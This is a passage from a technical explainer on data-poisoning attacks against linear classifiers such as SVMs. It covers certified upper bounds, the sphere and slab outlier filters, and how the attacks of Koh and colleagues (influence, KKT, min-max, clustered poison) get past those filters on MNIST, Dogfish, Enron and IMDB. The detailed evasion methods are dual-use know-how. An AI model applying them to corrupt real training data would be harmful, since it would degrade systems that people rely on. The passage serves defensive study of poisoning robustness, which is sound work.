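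For the sphere filter the worst loss has a simple formula. The attacker starts from the centre of a class and moves the full radius in the direction that lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ fastest, which gives a loss of

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖)

Combining the sphere with the slab turns the search into one quadratic program for each label, and a solver can handle each program. The attacker uses whichever label gives the higher value.

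### The bound on the hundred points

Take the filter of radius 1.5 and a budget of ε = 0.1, which allows ten false points. For positive θ the worst feasible point is x = −0.5 with the label + (or x = 0.5 with the label −), and its loss is 1 + 0.5θ. The bound is therefore

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5θ)

U falls by 0.95 per unit of θ between 0 and 1, and rises by 0.05 per unit above 1. For negative θ it is higher than at zero. The minimum is U = 0.15, at θ = 1, so no attack of this size can raise the average hinge loss above 0.15. The classifier therefore misclassifies at most 15 per cent of honest points.

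The attacker can do no harm in this example. Ten points at −0.5 pull θ down with a slope of only 0.05, while the clean points push it up with a slope of 1 until θ reaches 1. Every attack that passes the filter therefore leaves θ at 1 or higher, where the clean loss is 0. The whole 0.15 is the loss on the ten false points, which a good model should misclassify.

In this example, the bound is loose only because it includes the loss on the poison. The filter deletes no clean points, and if future points also lie at +1 and −1 in equal numbers, the clean training loss equals the test loss. Reversing the order of moves adds no looseness either, because retraining on ten points at −0.5 gives a total of exactly 0.15, so M = 0.15 as well.

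A weaker filter lets the attacker place false points further away. If a false point labelled + can lie as far out as −d, the slope of U between 0 and 1 is −1 + εd. While εd is below 1, the minimum stays at θ = 1 and the bound is ε(1 + d). Once εd exceeds 1, the minimum moves to θ = 0 and the bound becomes 1 + ε. At θ = 0 the classifier gives every input a score of zero, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.1, this happens when the attacker can place points beyond −10.

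| Filter radius | Farthest false point | Bound | Highest clean loss an attack can cause | Clean points misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | none |
| 6 | −5 | 0.60 | 0 | none |
| 10 | −9 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| 13 | −12 | 1.10 | just under 1.10 | all 100 |

The condition εd > 1 is the same one that reverses the undefended classifier, where the number of false points times their distance had to exceed 100. The bound rises far too early to show when this reversal happens. It passes 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, at a radius of 5, although attacks remain harmless up to a radius of 11. Past that point the bound is almost exact. For example, ten points at −10.1 give θ = −0.099 and a clean loss of 1.099. The model fits these points perfectly, so including their loss adds nothing to the bound.

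Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a later bound of the same form in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* It is the clean loss of the best unpoisoned model plus ε times the loss at the projected constraint size, their term for the width of the feasible set along the model's weight vector. On the hundred points with a radius of 1.5, the width is 5 and the hinge loss at that distance is 6, so the bound is 0.6, four times the 2017 figure. The later bound has the advantage of separating the properties that make a dataset hard to poison. Classes far apart with little spread lower the first term, and a narrow feasible set lowers the second.

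Suya and colleagues also solved a one-dimensional problem exactly. Their two classes follow bell curves, and the classifier's weight must be either +1 or −1, with an adjustable constant term. They proved that the best attack needs only the two extreme positions, each with the wrong label, and derived a condition under which it flips the weight's sign. If the bell curves shrink to the points +1 and −1, the condition becomes ε(1 + u) ≥ 2, where u is the farthest permitted position. At ε = 0.1, u must be at least 19, compared with 10 in the earlier example. The earlier classifier is easier to reverse because it can shrink its weight towards zero, so its clean loss when reversed is little more than 1, compared with 2 for a weight of −1.

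### Computing a bound and an attack together

The lowest point of U is easy to find by hand when the model has one weight, but finding it with thousands of weights takes a search. U is convex whatever the shape of F, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 carries out the search and assembles an attack as it goes.

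The algorithm starts with θ = 0, a running total z = 0, a scaling factor λ = 1/η (where η is the step size) and a best bound U* of infinity. It then repeats these steps εn times, once for each example that the attacker may add:

1. Find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current θ, and record it.
2. Compute U(θ), which is the clean loss plus ε times the loss of that example. If this is lower than U*, make it the new U*.
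3. Compute g, the gradient of U at θ. This is the average gradient over the clean data plus ε times the gradient at the recorded example.
4. Subtract g from z. If z/λ would be longer than ρ, raise λ until its length is ρ. Set θ = z/λ.

The first step needs the quadratic programs described above. The second gives a valid bound at any θ, so the bound never gets worse as the search goes on. The last two steps move θ downhill on U. Since z accumulates every gradient so far, each new θ depends on all of them. This method is called dual averaging. At the end, U* is the upper bound and the εn recorded examples are the candidate attack.

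The search simulates an attacker who repeatedly adds the example that the current model handles worst, with the model adjusting after each addition. If the same example stays the worst throughout, the attack consists of copies of it. If the model learns to handle that example, another becomes the worst, and the attack comes to include several different examples.

For the hundred points, ε = 0.1 gives ten rounds, and this example uses η = 0.5 and ρ = 2. At θ = 0 every feasible example has a loss of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary; here it is x = −0.5 with the label +. At this point U is 1.1 and its slope is −0.95. θ moves to 0.475, then to 0.95, then to 1.425, which overshoots the minimum at 1. Beyond the minimum the slope is only 0.05, so θ decreases slowly and is 1.275 in the tenth round. The lowest value of U over the ten rounds is 0.164. All ten recorded points are at −0.5, and a model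 retrained with them has a total loss of 0.15, so M lies between 0.15 and 0.164.

### Why the two numbers meet

Steinhardt and colleagues' Proposition 1 guarantees that the gap between the upper bound and the candidate attack closes as the number of rounds grows. The proof uses regret, a concept from online learning, which studies algorithms that must make each decision in a series before seeing its outcome. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ, chosen in hindsight, over the same rounds.

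In round t, let the loss of any θ be its clean loss plus ε times its loss on the example recorded in that round. The algorithm's θ in that round has a loss of exactly U(θ), because the recorded example is the worst one for it. The algorithm's average loss over all rounds is therefore the average of these U(θ) values.

For a single fixed θ, the average is the clean loss plus ε times its average loss on the recorded examples. There are εn of these, so each carries a weight of ε/(εn) = 1/n, the same weight that a clean example has. The average is therefore (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), where D_p is the candidate attack. The best θ in hindsight is simply the model that the defender would get by training on the clean data and the attack. It follows that

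average of U − training loss under the attack = average regret

The best bound U* is no higher than the average of U. The training loss under the attack is no higher than M, because the attack is one of the poison sets that M takes the maximum over. So M lies between the training loss under the attack and U*, and those two differ by at most the average regret. In the ten-round example, the average of U was 0.312 and the average regret was 0.162, but the actual gap was only 0.014. The guarantee is loose there because the average includes the poor early rounds.

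A NIPS 2017 reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper doubted that the candidate attack gives a lower bound on M. The reviewer saw no reason why the algorithm's interim models should belong to the game's solution, but accepted after the response that they do not have to. M is the highest loss that any permitted attack can cause after the defender retrains, so retraining on any one of these attacks gives a loss no higher than M.

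What remains is to show that the average regret vanishes. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) gives a regret of at most √2·RG√T for a standard form of dual averaging after T rounds, where R limits the length of θ and G limits the length of the gradients. Dividing by T leaves an average of √2·RG/√T. Algorithm 1 changes λ as it runs, so this result does not apply directly. Steinhardt and colleagues stated a similar bound of their own,

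ρ²/(2η) + Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²/(2λₜ)

but left out the proof as beyond the paper's scope. With a suitable step size it makes the average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√T. When the limit ρ forces λ to grow steadily, the rate improves to log(T)/T.

The number of rounds equals the number of poisoned examples, so the guarantee is weak for small datasets. If R and G are both 1 and ε = 0.03, 1,000 clean examples give 30 rounds, and the standard formula allows a gap of 0.26. For 100,000 clean examples, it allows a gap of 0.026. A defender who cares only about the upper bound can run more rounds, since U(θ) is valid at every θ.

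A small gap means the algorithm has found M, but M may still be far from the true damage. On the hundred points, the gap can close completely at 0.15 even though the attack does no harm to honest data. An evaluator should therefore also train on the candidate attack and compare the resulting test loss with U*.

### When the attacker can move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the training data, which may already contain poison. Such a defence is called data-dependent. The attacker can use part of the budget to shift the centres, which also shifts the feasible set.

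In the hundred-point example, if the attacker adds ten false points at x, the estimated centre of the + class is (50 + 10x)/60. At x = −0.8 the centre moves from 1 to 0.7, exactly 1.5 from the false points, so they pass the filter. With the oracle filter they could reach only −0.5. The bound is therefore 0.18, up from 0.15 with the oracle filter. The effect grows faster than the budget, because a larger group of false points also moves the centre further. With 30 false points the attacker can reach −1.4, and the bound is 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the oracle.

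The analysis becomes harder as well. With a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given θ was εn copies of one example. Now each false example affects which others pass, so the attacker must choose them all together. Steinhardt and colleagues made this more tractable by letting the attacker choose any probability distribution π over examples, in place of a list of εn separate ones. The new bound is

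Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × (the largest average loss under any π that passes the filter it produces)

Allowing all distributions gives the attacker more choice, so this change can only raise the bound. Reversing the order of moves also keeps the bound valid, since that inequality holds in every game. But Proposition 1, which guarantees that the bound and the candidate attack meet, no longer holds. Its proof combined the examples from all the rounds and treated the result as a permitted attack. With a movable filter, a mixture of permitted attacks may not be permitted.

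Ten false points at −0.8 with the label + pass the filter, as shown above, and by symmetry so do ten at +0.8 with the label −. An equal mix of the two attacks, with five points of each kind, fails. Five points at −0.8 move the centre of the + class only to 0.84, which is 1.64 away from them, so the filter deletes them. It deletes the five at +0.8 for the same reason. The set of permitted distributions is therefore not convex.

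Steinhardt and colleagues therefore used Algorithm 1 without its guarantee. In each round they found the worst distribution for the current θ, drew εn examples from it as a candidate attack, and kept the best candidate at the end. Without the guarantee, one can judge how tight the two bounds are only by measuring the gap between them.

For an SVM with sphere and slab filters, four points are enough to form the worst distribution, even though an attack could use any number of points in thousands of dimensions. Suppose an attack adds two false points to the + class, both with a positive hinge loss. Replacing them with two copies of their midpoint leaves the class centre where it was, so the filter doesn't change. The midpoint passes the filter because the allowed region is convex once the centres are fixed. The average loss also stays the same, because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is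 positive. Points with zero loss can be merged in the same way. Each class therefore needs at most one point with a positive loss, which adds to the loss, and one with zero loss, which can help the attack only by moving the centre.

Suppose next that the attacker has decided how to divide the budget among the four points. The filter's rules and the average loss then depend only on the inner products between seven vectors (the four false points, the two clean class centres and θ). These inner products form a 7 × 7 table, called a Gram matrix, and the rules and the loss are linear in its entries. A table of numbers is a possible Gram matrix if it is positive semidefinite, which roughly means that no combination of the vectors would have a negative squared length. Maximising the loss under the filter's rules and this condition is therefore a semidefinite program, which standard software can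 solve. The table is 7 × 7 whether the examples have 784 features or 90,000, and the solution can be converted back into feature vectors.

The budget is divided into four shares that must add up to 1, so only three can be chosen freely. Steinhardt and colleagues sampled many divisions at random and kept the one with the highest loss. If the sampling misses the worst division, the computed value of Ũ is too low, so the data-dependent bound involves one more approximation than the oracle bound.

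The formula also assumes that every false example passes the filter, but an attacker can add examples that don't. Suppose the attacker adds ten false points labelled + to the hundred points, one at −662 and nine at −12. This moves the estimated centre of the + class to −12, so a filter of radius 1.5 deletes the point at −662 and all 50 honest + points but keeps the other nine false points. Training on the remaining data reverses the classifier. The bound does not cover this attack, because its derivation assumes that the filter leaves the clean data mostly intact. A defender would probably notice that the filter had deleted every honest example in a class. The defender could also set the radius from the data or use a median instead of the average, but those are different filters and need their own analysis.

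### What the method requires

The derivation needs a convex loss, such as the hinge loss of an SVM or the logistic loss, because the bound assumes that training finds the model that minimises the total loss. A neural network's loss has many local minima. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to steer training into a bad one, which would invalidate the upper bound, although the algorithm might still be useful for generating attacks.

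The defender must also be able to find the worst example in F efficiently. For linear classifiers this means maximising a linear function over F, which is often possible even when the features are whole numbers, such as word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that other filters could fit the framework, such as one that uses a language model to reject unnatural text.

In practice, the main restriction is that the algorithm needs the clean data as input. A company that trains on users' emails cannot tell which are clean, so it cannot compute the bound on its own data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the bound as a tool for the design stage. An engineer can take public datasets believed to be clean, compute the bound for several filters and attack budgets, and choose a filter that does well on all of them. This gives some confidence in the deployed system but no guarantee.

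One reviewer warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate", which has a strong meaning in complexity theory, and another wanted the approximations spelled out more precisely. The reviewer who had questioned Proposition 1 also objected to calling a dataset "resilient", since each result applies to one type of classifier trained in one way. With a different model, data that look resilient with an SVM might be easy to poison, and data that look vulnerable might be safer.

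## 2017: what the bound showed on images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their algorithm on four two-class datasets, training an SVM on each and applying the sphere and slab filters together. The sizes and clean error rates below come from a follow-up on the same data, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018).

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test examples | Error without poison |
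| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 2,163 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 600 | 1.3% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 1,035 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Favourable or unfavourable film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 25,000 | 11.9% |

The features are pixels for digit images, word counts for texts, and, for photographs, 2,048 numbers that an existing neural network computes from each image.

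In the paper's figure showing the two filters, the thresholds are at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone removes 30 per cent of the clean examples. One reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' submission complained that it did not report the thresholds or the values of ρ and η used in the experiments.

### Images and an oracle filter

With the oracle filter, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the test error above 4 per cent on either image dataset, even at a budget of ε = 0.3 (about 3,900 false digits or 540 false photographs). The upper bound on the hinge loss stayed below 0.1. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, they could certify an error of at most 7 per cent on MNIST-1-7 and 10 per cent on Dogfish. In the 2012 experiments, which had no filter and only 100 training digits, one false digit raised the error to 15–20 per cent.

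A bound this low implies that the filter is very tight. At ε = 0.3, a U(θ) below 0.1 means that the worst loss in the feasible set is below 0.34, while a misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. The feasible set therefore contains no example, real or invented, that this θ would misclassify, so although the attacker may submit 3,900 digits, any that pass the filter have labels that a good classifier would also give them. On the hundred points, the filter of radius 1.5 was looser, because it let through points labelled + on the wrong side of zero.

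Steinhardt and colleagues compared their candidate attack with two older methods, gradient ascent and label flipping. The gradient ascent followed the 2012 attack but moved each false point back into the feasible set whenever it left. Both methods did clearly less damage than the candidate attack. Label flipping could use few points, because a clean digit with its label reversed can pass this filter only if the good classifier already misclassifies it.

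Someone who tested only the two older attacks would also have found the image datasets hard to poison, but could not have ruled out a much stronger attack. The candidate attack's training loss nearly reached the upper bound, so no other attack can raise that loss much further.

The experiments did not require the false MNIST digits to have pixel values between 0 and 1, as real ones must. Suya and colleagues criticise the 2017 evaluation, among others, for generating invalid poisoning points. This criticism matters for claims that an attack succeeded, but it does not affect the certificate, because a limit that holds for all points in the feasible set also holds for the subset that are possible images.

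### Whole words and fractions of words

A false film review must contain each word a whole number of times, so finding the worst feasible example means solving an integer quadratic program, which can be very slow with thousands of words. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore computed the upper bound with a relaxation that allows fractional counts, such as 0.3 occurrences of a word. This adds impossible reviews to the feasible set, so the bound remains valid but may be higher than necessary.

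An attack still needs whole-number counts. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues used a commercial solver to look for good whole-number solutions, though it was not guaranteed to find the best one. IMDB was too large for the solver, so they rounded the fractional solution at random. A count of 2.3, for example, becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, which leaves the average unchanged.

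Random rounding moves the review further from the class centre. Suppose the centre is at zero and the fractional review has a count of 0.01 for each of 10,000 words. Its distance from the centre is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. After rounding, about 100 of the words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so the distance is about √100 = 10. A sphere filter that passes the fractional review may therefore delete the rounded one. Koh and colleagues explain that the 2017 attack allowed for this by setting a stricter distance limit before rounding, which left the attacker fewer options and generally weakened the attack.

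With ε = 0.03, or 750 false reviews, the attack still raised the test error on IMDB from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the defender in this experiment knew the true class centres. The classifier got roughly 2,750 more of the 25,000 test reviews wrong.

On both text datasets, the upper bound was far above the damage the attack achieved. Proposition 1's guarantee that the two converge applies only if the algorithm finds the worst feasible example in every round, and here it found approximations. The gap could mean that the relaxed bound was too pessimistic, that the attack was too weak, or both. The attack's weakness probably explains at least part of the gap, since Koh and colleagues later reached 29 per cent error on IMDB with the same budget, though against somewhat different filters.

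Steinhardt and colleagues showed that IMDB is vulnerable by training a model on the poisoned data and counting its mistakes. This test uses none of the approximations behind the image certificates, so the uncertainty about the bound does not weaken the finding.

### Why irrelevant features help the attacker

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's weakness to its high dimensionality and many irrelevant features. Most of the 89,527 words are poor indicators of whether the reviewer liked the film, but each gives the attacker another direction in which to move a false review.

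The sphere filter has to be wide enough to keep honest reviews, which differ in many irrelevant words. If features are independent with standard deviation 1, the typical distance from the centre is about 28 for 784 features and 299 for 89,527. Irrelevant features increase this distance without moving the class centres further apart, and the slab filter still allows points in most of the extra space.

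The attacker can use that room because a trained classifier never ignores irrelevant words completely. Some of them occur more often in favourable training reviews by chance, so they receive small weights. Suppose the part of θ for irrelevant features has length 0.03. An attacker who moves a false example the full radius against it adds 0.03 × 28 = 0.84 to the loss in the smaller space, but 0.03 × 299, or about 9, in the larger one. Most words are rare, so real word counts are less uniform than this, and the figures show only the direction of the effect, not its size.

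The honest data also has little influence on the weights of rare words. If a word occurs in 20 of the 25,000 honest reviews, an attacker who puts it in all 750 false ones will mostly determine its weight. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did most of its damage through less common words for a similar reason.

Measurements by Suya and colleagues fit this explanation. Suya and colleagues attacked undefended linear SVMs using a 3 per cent budget and recorded the largest rise in error from any of several attacks. They also measured how far apart the class averages were along the clean model's weight vector. The table gives that separation relative to the spread within the classes and to the width of the region where the attacker may place points.

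| Dataset | Rise in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of permitted region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The clean error rate is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can poison a dataset. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3 per cent of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2 per cent, but an attack could raise it by 33.1 points. On the Adult census dataset, the clean error was 21.5 per cent and the best attack added only 3.2 points. Suya and colleagues claim that their two ratios correlate with vulnerability, but leave open whether they cause it.

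They also tried the sphere and slab filters on Enron. The attacks raised the error from 2.9 to 34.8 per cent without the filters and from 3.2 to 28.8 per cent with them. The filters narrowed the permitted region roughly tenfold relative to the separation, but the classes overlapped as much as before. Filtering can restrict the attacker somewhat, but the defender needs better features to make spam and legitimate email easier to tell apart.

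### When the filter learns from the poison

Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a data-dependent defence, whose class centres come from the poisoned data, and used their semidefinite program to construct the attack. At ε = 0.3 the results were very different:

| Dataset | Test error, clean | Test error, poisoned | Hinge loss, clean | Hinge loss, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
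| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Dogfish | 1% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.59 |

An error of 40 per cent is close to guessing. The filters follow the same rules as before, and only the source of the centres has changed.

When the two classes are equally large and the attacker gives every false example the same label, a budget of ε = 0.3 lets false examples make up 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of that class, which is enough to move its centre a long way. The sphere moves with the centre, but the slab also turns, because the line between the centres changes direction.

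To see what the turn does, suppose there are two features and the honest classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first feature separates them. The attacker adds 30 false points for every 100 honest ones, all at (−1, 2.58) and labelled +. Their first feature has the same value as the centre of the other class. The oracle slab filter gives them a score of |−2 × 2| = 4, so it deletes them at any threshold below 4.

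The data-dependent filter computes a new + centre at (0.25, 0.97). The line from the − centre to this point slopes upwards, and the line from the new + centre to the false points is perpendicular to it. Their slab score is now (−1.25 × 1.25) + (1.61 × 0.97), which is zero apart from rounding, so the filter treats them as perfectly typical even though their first feature is that of a − example. They are about 2.04 from the new + centre, so a sphere filter of radius 2.1 would also let them through.

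In this small example, the SVM could still use the second feature to tell the false points from the honest negative points, so the attacker has fooled only the filter. In the attack on the digits, the attacker had 784 features and could also divide the budget, using some false points to rotate the slab and others to shift the classifier.

With a smaller budget, the attacker has to place the points much further out to turn the slab enough. At ε = 0.05, the poisoned points make up only an eleventh of the + class. To get a slab score of zero with the same first feature, they would need to be at (−1, 6.32), about 6.0 from the estimated centre, and a sphere filter of radius 3 would delete them. Koh and colleagues likewise observe that a large budget can change the slab's direction considerably, while the sphere is harder to disturb.

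This fits the results for small budgets. Steinhardt and colleagues found both image datasets safe up to ε = 0.05, with a training loss of at most 0.12, which still allows some damage. On Dogfish, an attack by Koh and colleagues raised the test error from 1 to 5 per cent with a 1 per cent budget, and to 8 per cent with a 3 per cent budget. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker more favourable conditions. They tested each filter separately, deleted only 5 per cent of each class, and let the attacker see the test images. Dogfish also has about as many features as training examples, which may let an attacker exploit overfitting.

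Finding the 40 per cent attack on the digits required planning the poison and the filter's response together. Koh and colleagues tried an improved gradient attack on MNIST-1-7 at the same budget. The error rose by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker treated the filter as fixed, and by 7.5 points when the attacker recomputed it after each step, still far short of the 39 points in 2017. They suggest that they may have tuned the attack badly, or that gradient methods work poorly with large budgets. The pixel limits, which they enforced, may also account for some of the difference. A defender who had tested the filter only with the attack that treated it as fixed would have thought that 3,900 false digits had almost no effect on it.

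Koh and colleagues call a 30 per cent budget less realistic and use 3 per cent or less in their main experiments. That seems right for a public website with many users, but less obviously so where one party supplies a large part of the data.

### "Certified" and "approximate"

The 2017 paper has *Certified Defenses* in its title, but its abstract describes "approximate upper bounds" that depend on two assumptions: the dataset is large enough for the training loss to predict the test loss, and outliers among the honest examples have little effect on the model.

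The image results depend heavily on the first assumption. The theorem by Kakade and colleagues gives a strict allowance for the difference between training and test loss. With ρR = 5, the illustrative value used earlier, and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance is 0.15 for the 13,007 digits and 0.41 for the 1,800 photographs. Adding these to the certified figures would raise the limits from 7 to 22 per cent for the digits and from 10 to 51 per cent for the photographs, and 51 per cent is no better than guessing. Such allowances are usually pessimistic, and the tested attacks gave no sign of such a large difference. Still, the 7 and 10 per cent figures are closer to careful estimates than to proven limits on test error.

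The abstract also says that the two image datasets are resilient "even under a simple defense". That defence is the oracle, which nobody can deploy exactly, and the version that a defender could deploy failed badly at the same budget. A reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper rightly asked them to give more prominence to the weakness of data-dependent defences, since that weakness is the result with the clearest practical use.

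The experiments support comparisons between defences on a known dataset. On the digits, they show that a defender facing an attacker with a large budget gains far more from trustworthy centres than from the filter rule alone. A defender could get close to the oracle by checking a few hundred examples of each class by hand and computing the centres only from those. With 784 independent features of standard deviation 1, a centre estimated from 400 checked examples would be off by about 1.4 units, against a filter radius of about 28, and the attacker could not move it. Whether the filter would protect a particular company's model depends on that company's data and on how much of it is false.

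## 2018 to 2021: attacks that pass the outlier filters, and robust estimation

The 2017 experiments covered two filters, and the worst damage to the image datasets needed a 30 per cent budget. In a follow-up posted in 2018 and revised in 2021, Koh and colleagues attacked five filters with a budget of 3 per cent or less. The defender computed each filter from the poisoned training set and deleted the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the test error against each of the five filters.

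### Five filters and how poison passes them

| Filter | What it measures | How a false example passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to centre (the sphere filter) | Distance from the centre of its own class | It stays inside the radius |
| Slab | Distance from that centre along the line between the two centres | It stays close along that line |
| Training loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included | The poison changes the model until the model fits it |
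| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | Distance from the few directions that hold most of the data | Enough poison points the same way to create such a direction |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Other false examples lie beside it |

The loss filter removes the points with the highest loss, so it works well against attacks that fail to change the classifier, but it can delete honest points when an attack succeeds. In the example of a hundred points on a line, ten false points at −9 leave θ at 1 and have a loss of 10 each, so the filter removes them first. Ten false points at −12 reverse the classifier. Their loss is then zero, while each honest point has a loss of 1.083, so the filter deletes honest points.

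The SVD filter keeps just enough directions to account for 95 per cent of the data's total squared length. Suppose 1,000 honest emails have feature vectors of length 10, for a total squared length of 100,000, and 30 false emails of length 20 add another 12,000. If each false email points in its own direction, none of those directions holds more than 0.4 per cent of the total, and the filter can drop several of them. If all 30 point the same way, their direction holds 11 per cent, so the filter has to keep it and the false emails look normal. The junk traffic that Rubinstein and colleagues injected in 2008 misled a traffic detector in much the same way.

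The nearest-neighbours filter is the easiest of the five to fool. It would flag a single email far from all the others, but not six identical ones, because each of those has five neighbours at distance zero.

Clustering does little against the sphere and slab filters, because 3 per cent of the data cannot move a class centre far. To get past these filters, Koh and colleagues treated the attack as a constrained optimisation, searching for the false examples that raise the test loss most while staying inside the region the filters allow. The centres moved so little that the attacker could calculate this region once, from the clean data. Recalculating it after every step raised the error on the Enron emails by only a few percentage points.

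### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can put all the poison in one or two places without weakening the attack when the model is a two-class SVM and the filter allows a fixed, convex region for each class.

At the trained weights θ̂, the gradients of the margin term and of all the examples' losses add up to zero. A false example with a positive hinge loss contributes −yx to this sum, and one safely beyond the margin contributes nothing. The poison therefore influences θ̂ only through a total. Suppose the attacker has three false examples labelled +, at (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), all with positive loss. Three copies of their average, (1, 2), give the same total. The average also has a positive loss, and it lies inside the allowed region because that region is convex. Training therefore produces exactly the same θ̂. The same replacement works for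 the − class, which leaves two distinct points. (Examples exactly on the margin count only in part, so the theorem allows fractional numbers of copies.)

If the defender computes the filter from the poisoned data, moving the poisoned points also moves the region the filter allows, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. Koh and colleagues argue that clustering the poisoned points usually moves this region in the attacker's favour. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

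Text is harder to handle because random rounding scatters the copies. Koh and colleagues replaced the strict distance limit of 2017 with a limit on the expected squared distance after rounding, and repeated each rounded email two or three times to keep the clusters tight.

### Three ways to find the points

The influence attack uses the gradient method of 2012. It computes the gradient with influence functions and keeps the poisoned points within the region the filters allow. The attacker now moves only one point per class. Koh and colleagues also smoothed the hinge loss to give it some curvature, because the search otherwise tends to get stuck.

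The KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation must satisfy. The attacker first picks the weights the defender should end up with, called decoy parameters, and then looks for poison that makes those weights minimise the training loss. On the hundred points, suppose the defender minimises the average clean loss plus 0.1 times the loss at the false points plus ½θ², and the attacker wants θ = −0.05. For ten false points at −d with the label +, the slope of the training loss at θ = −0.05 is −1 + 0.1d − 0.05. Setting it to zero gives d = 10.5, so the attacker solves one equation instead of running a search that retrains the model at every step.

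Good decoy parameters do badly on the test data but fairly well on the clean training data, since otherwise a small amount of poison could not make the defender choose them. To find some, the attacker takes test examples on which the clean model already has a high loss, reverses their labels, adds several copies to the clean data and trains a model on the result. The attacker uses the relabelled examples only for this step and never passes them to the defender. For Enron, Koh and colleagues generated 99 sets of decoy parameters this way and kept the 48 most promising.

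The min-max attack adds decoy parameters to the 2017 algorithm, which repeatedly picks the feasible example with the highest loss. At a small budget, that algorithm tends to pick examples that the final model never fits. These examples raise the total loss, but the loss on clean data stays low and the loss filter catches them. The min-max attack also requires each example to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so the example pulls the model towards those parameters and its loss looks normal once the model reaches them.

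All the results below use a 3 per cent budget and a filter region calculated once from clean data. The error given is the lowest that the attack achieved against any of the five filters.

| Attack | Enron error (2.9% when clean) | IMDB error (11.9% when clean) | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
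| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, adding 124 false emails multiplied the error by eight. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed almost nothing to the defence. The sphere filter was essential, because without it the attacker could move the model as far as they liked. The influence attack still had no appreciable effect on the 1s and 7s of MNIST, which agrees with the 2017 certificate for small budgets.

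Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defender's training procedure and that the defender has too much data for anyone to read. Each poisoned email in their experiments is a list of word counts that need not match any sentence a person would write, so a human reviewer might well notice it.

### Older attacks and unfamiliar defenders

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. The earlier gradient attack, which moves every false email separately, never pushed the Enron error above 10 per cent. The 2017 algorithm, even with the improved rounding, reached 10.0 per cent against the loss filter. Reversing labels without changing the emails' contents did much less damage than the new attacks.

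Koh and colleagues tested their three new attacks when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trains the model. They designed the poison against an SVM trained to the exact minimum of its loss, then gave it to a defender who stopped after one pass through the data and to another who used logistic loss. All three attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage considerably. To pass that filter, the attacker has to predict which model the defender will have trained, whereas the other four filters depend only on where the examples are. The loss filter is therefore more useful against a poorly informed attacker than the main results suggest.

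### When regularisation helps the attacker

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights such as the margin term of an SVM, limits how much any one example can change the model. Koh and colleagues tested whether more of it defends against poisoning by varying the penalty's strength λ a hundredfold while the attacker kept assuming the middle value. With the sphere filter, which deletes the same emails whatever λ is, stronger regularisation generally increased the error.

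For example, suppose an SVM is trained on 100 honest emails with three features. In 90 of them the first feature equals the label (+1 or −1), in the other 10 the second feature does, and all remaining values are zero. The attacker adds three emails with features (0, −5, 5) and label +1. With very weak regularisation, the SVM learns weights close to (1, 1, 1.2), which fit all 103 emails. The third weight lets it fit the poisoned emails without changing its predictions on the honest ones, whose third feature is zero.

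Suppose the defender now uses a strong penalty, minimising ½‖θ‖² plus the average hinge loss. The weights become so small that every email has a positive loss, so θ is proportional to the sum of yx over the training set, which is (90, −5, 15). The second weight is negative, so the classifier gets all ten of the less common honest emails wrong. The penalty keeps the third weight too small to offset the poison.

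Koh and colleagues explain their result in the same way, saying that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the honest and the false emails at the same time. They also infer that their attacks do not depend on overfitting, because regularisation would have weakened them if they did. But the loss filter could catch more poison as the regularisation strength λ rose, so the best λ depends on which filter the defender uses.

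### Looking for a shared direction

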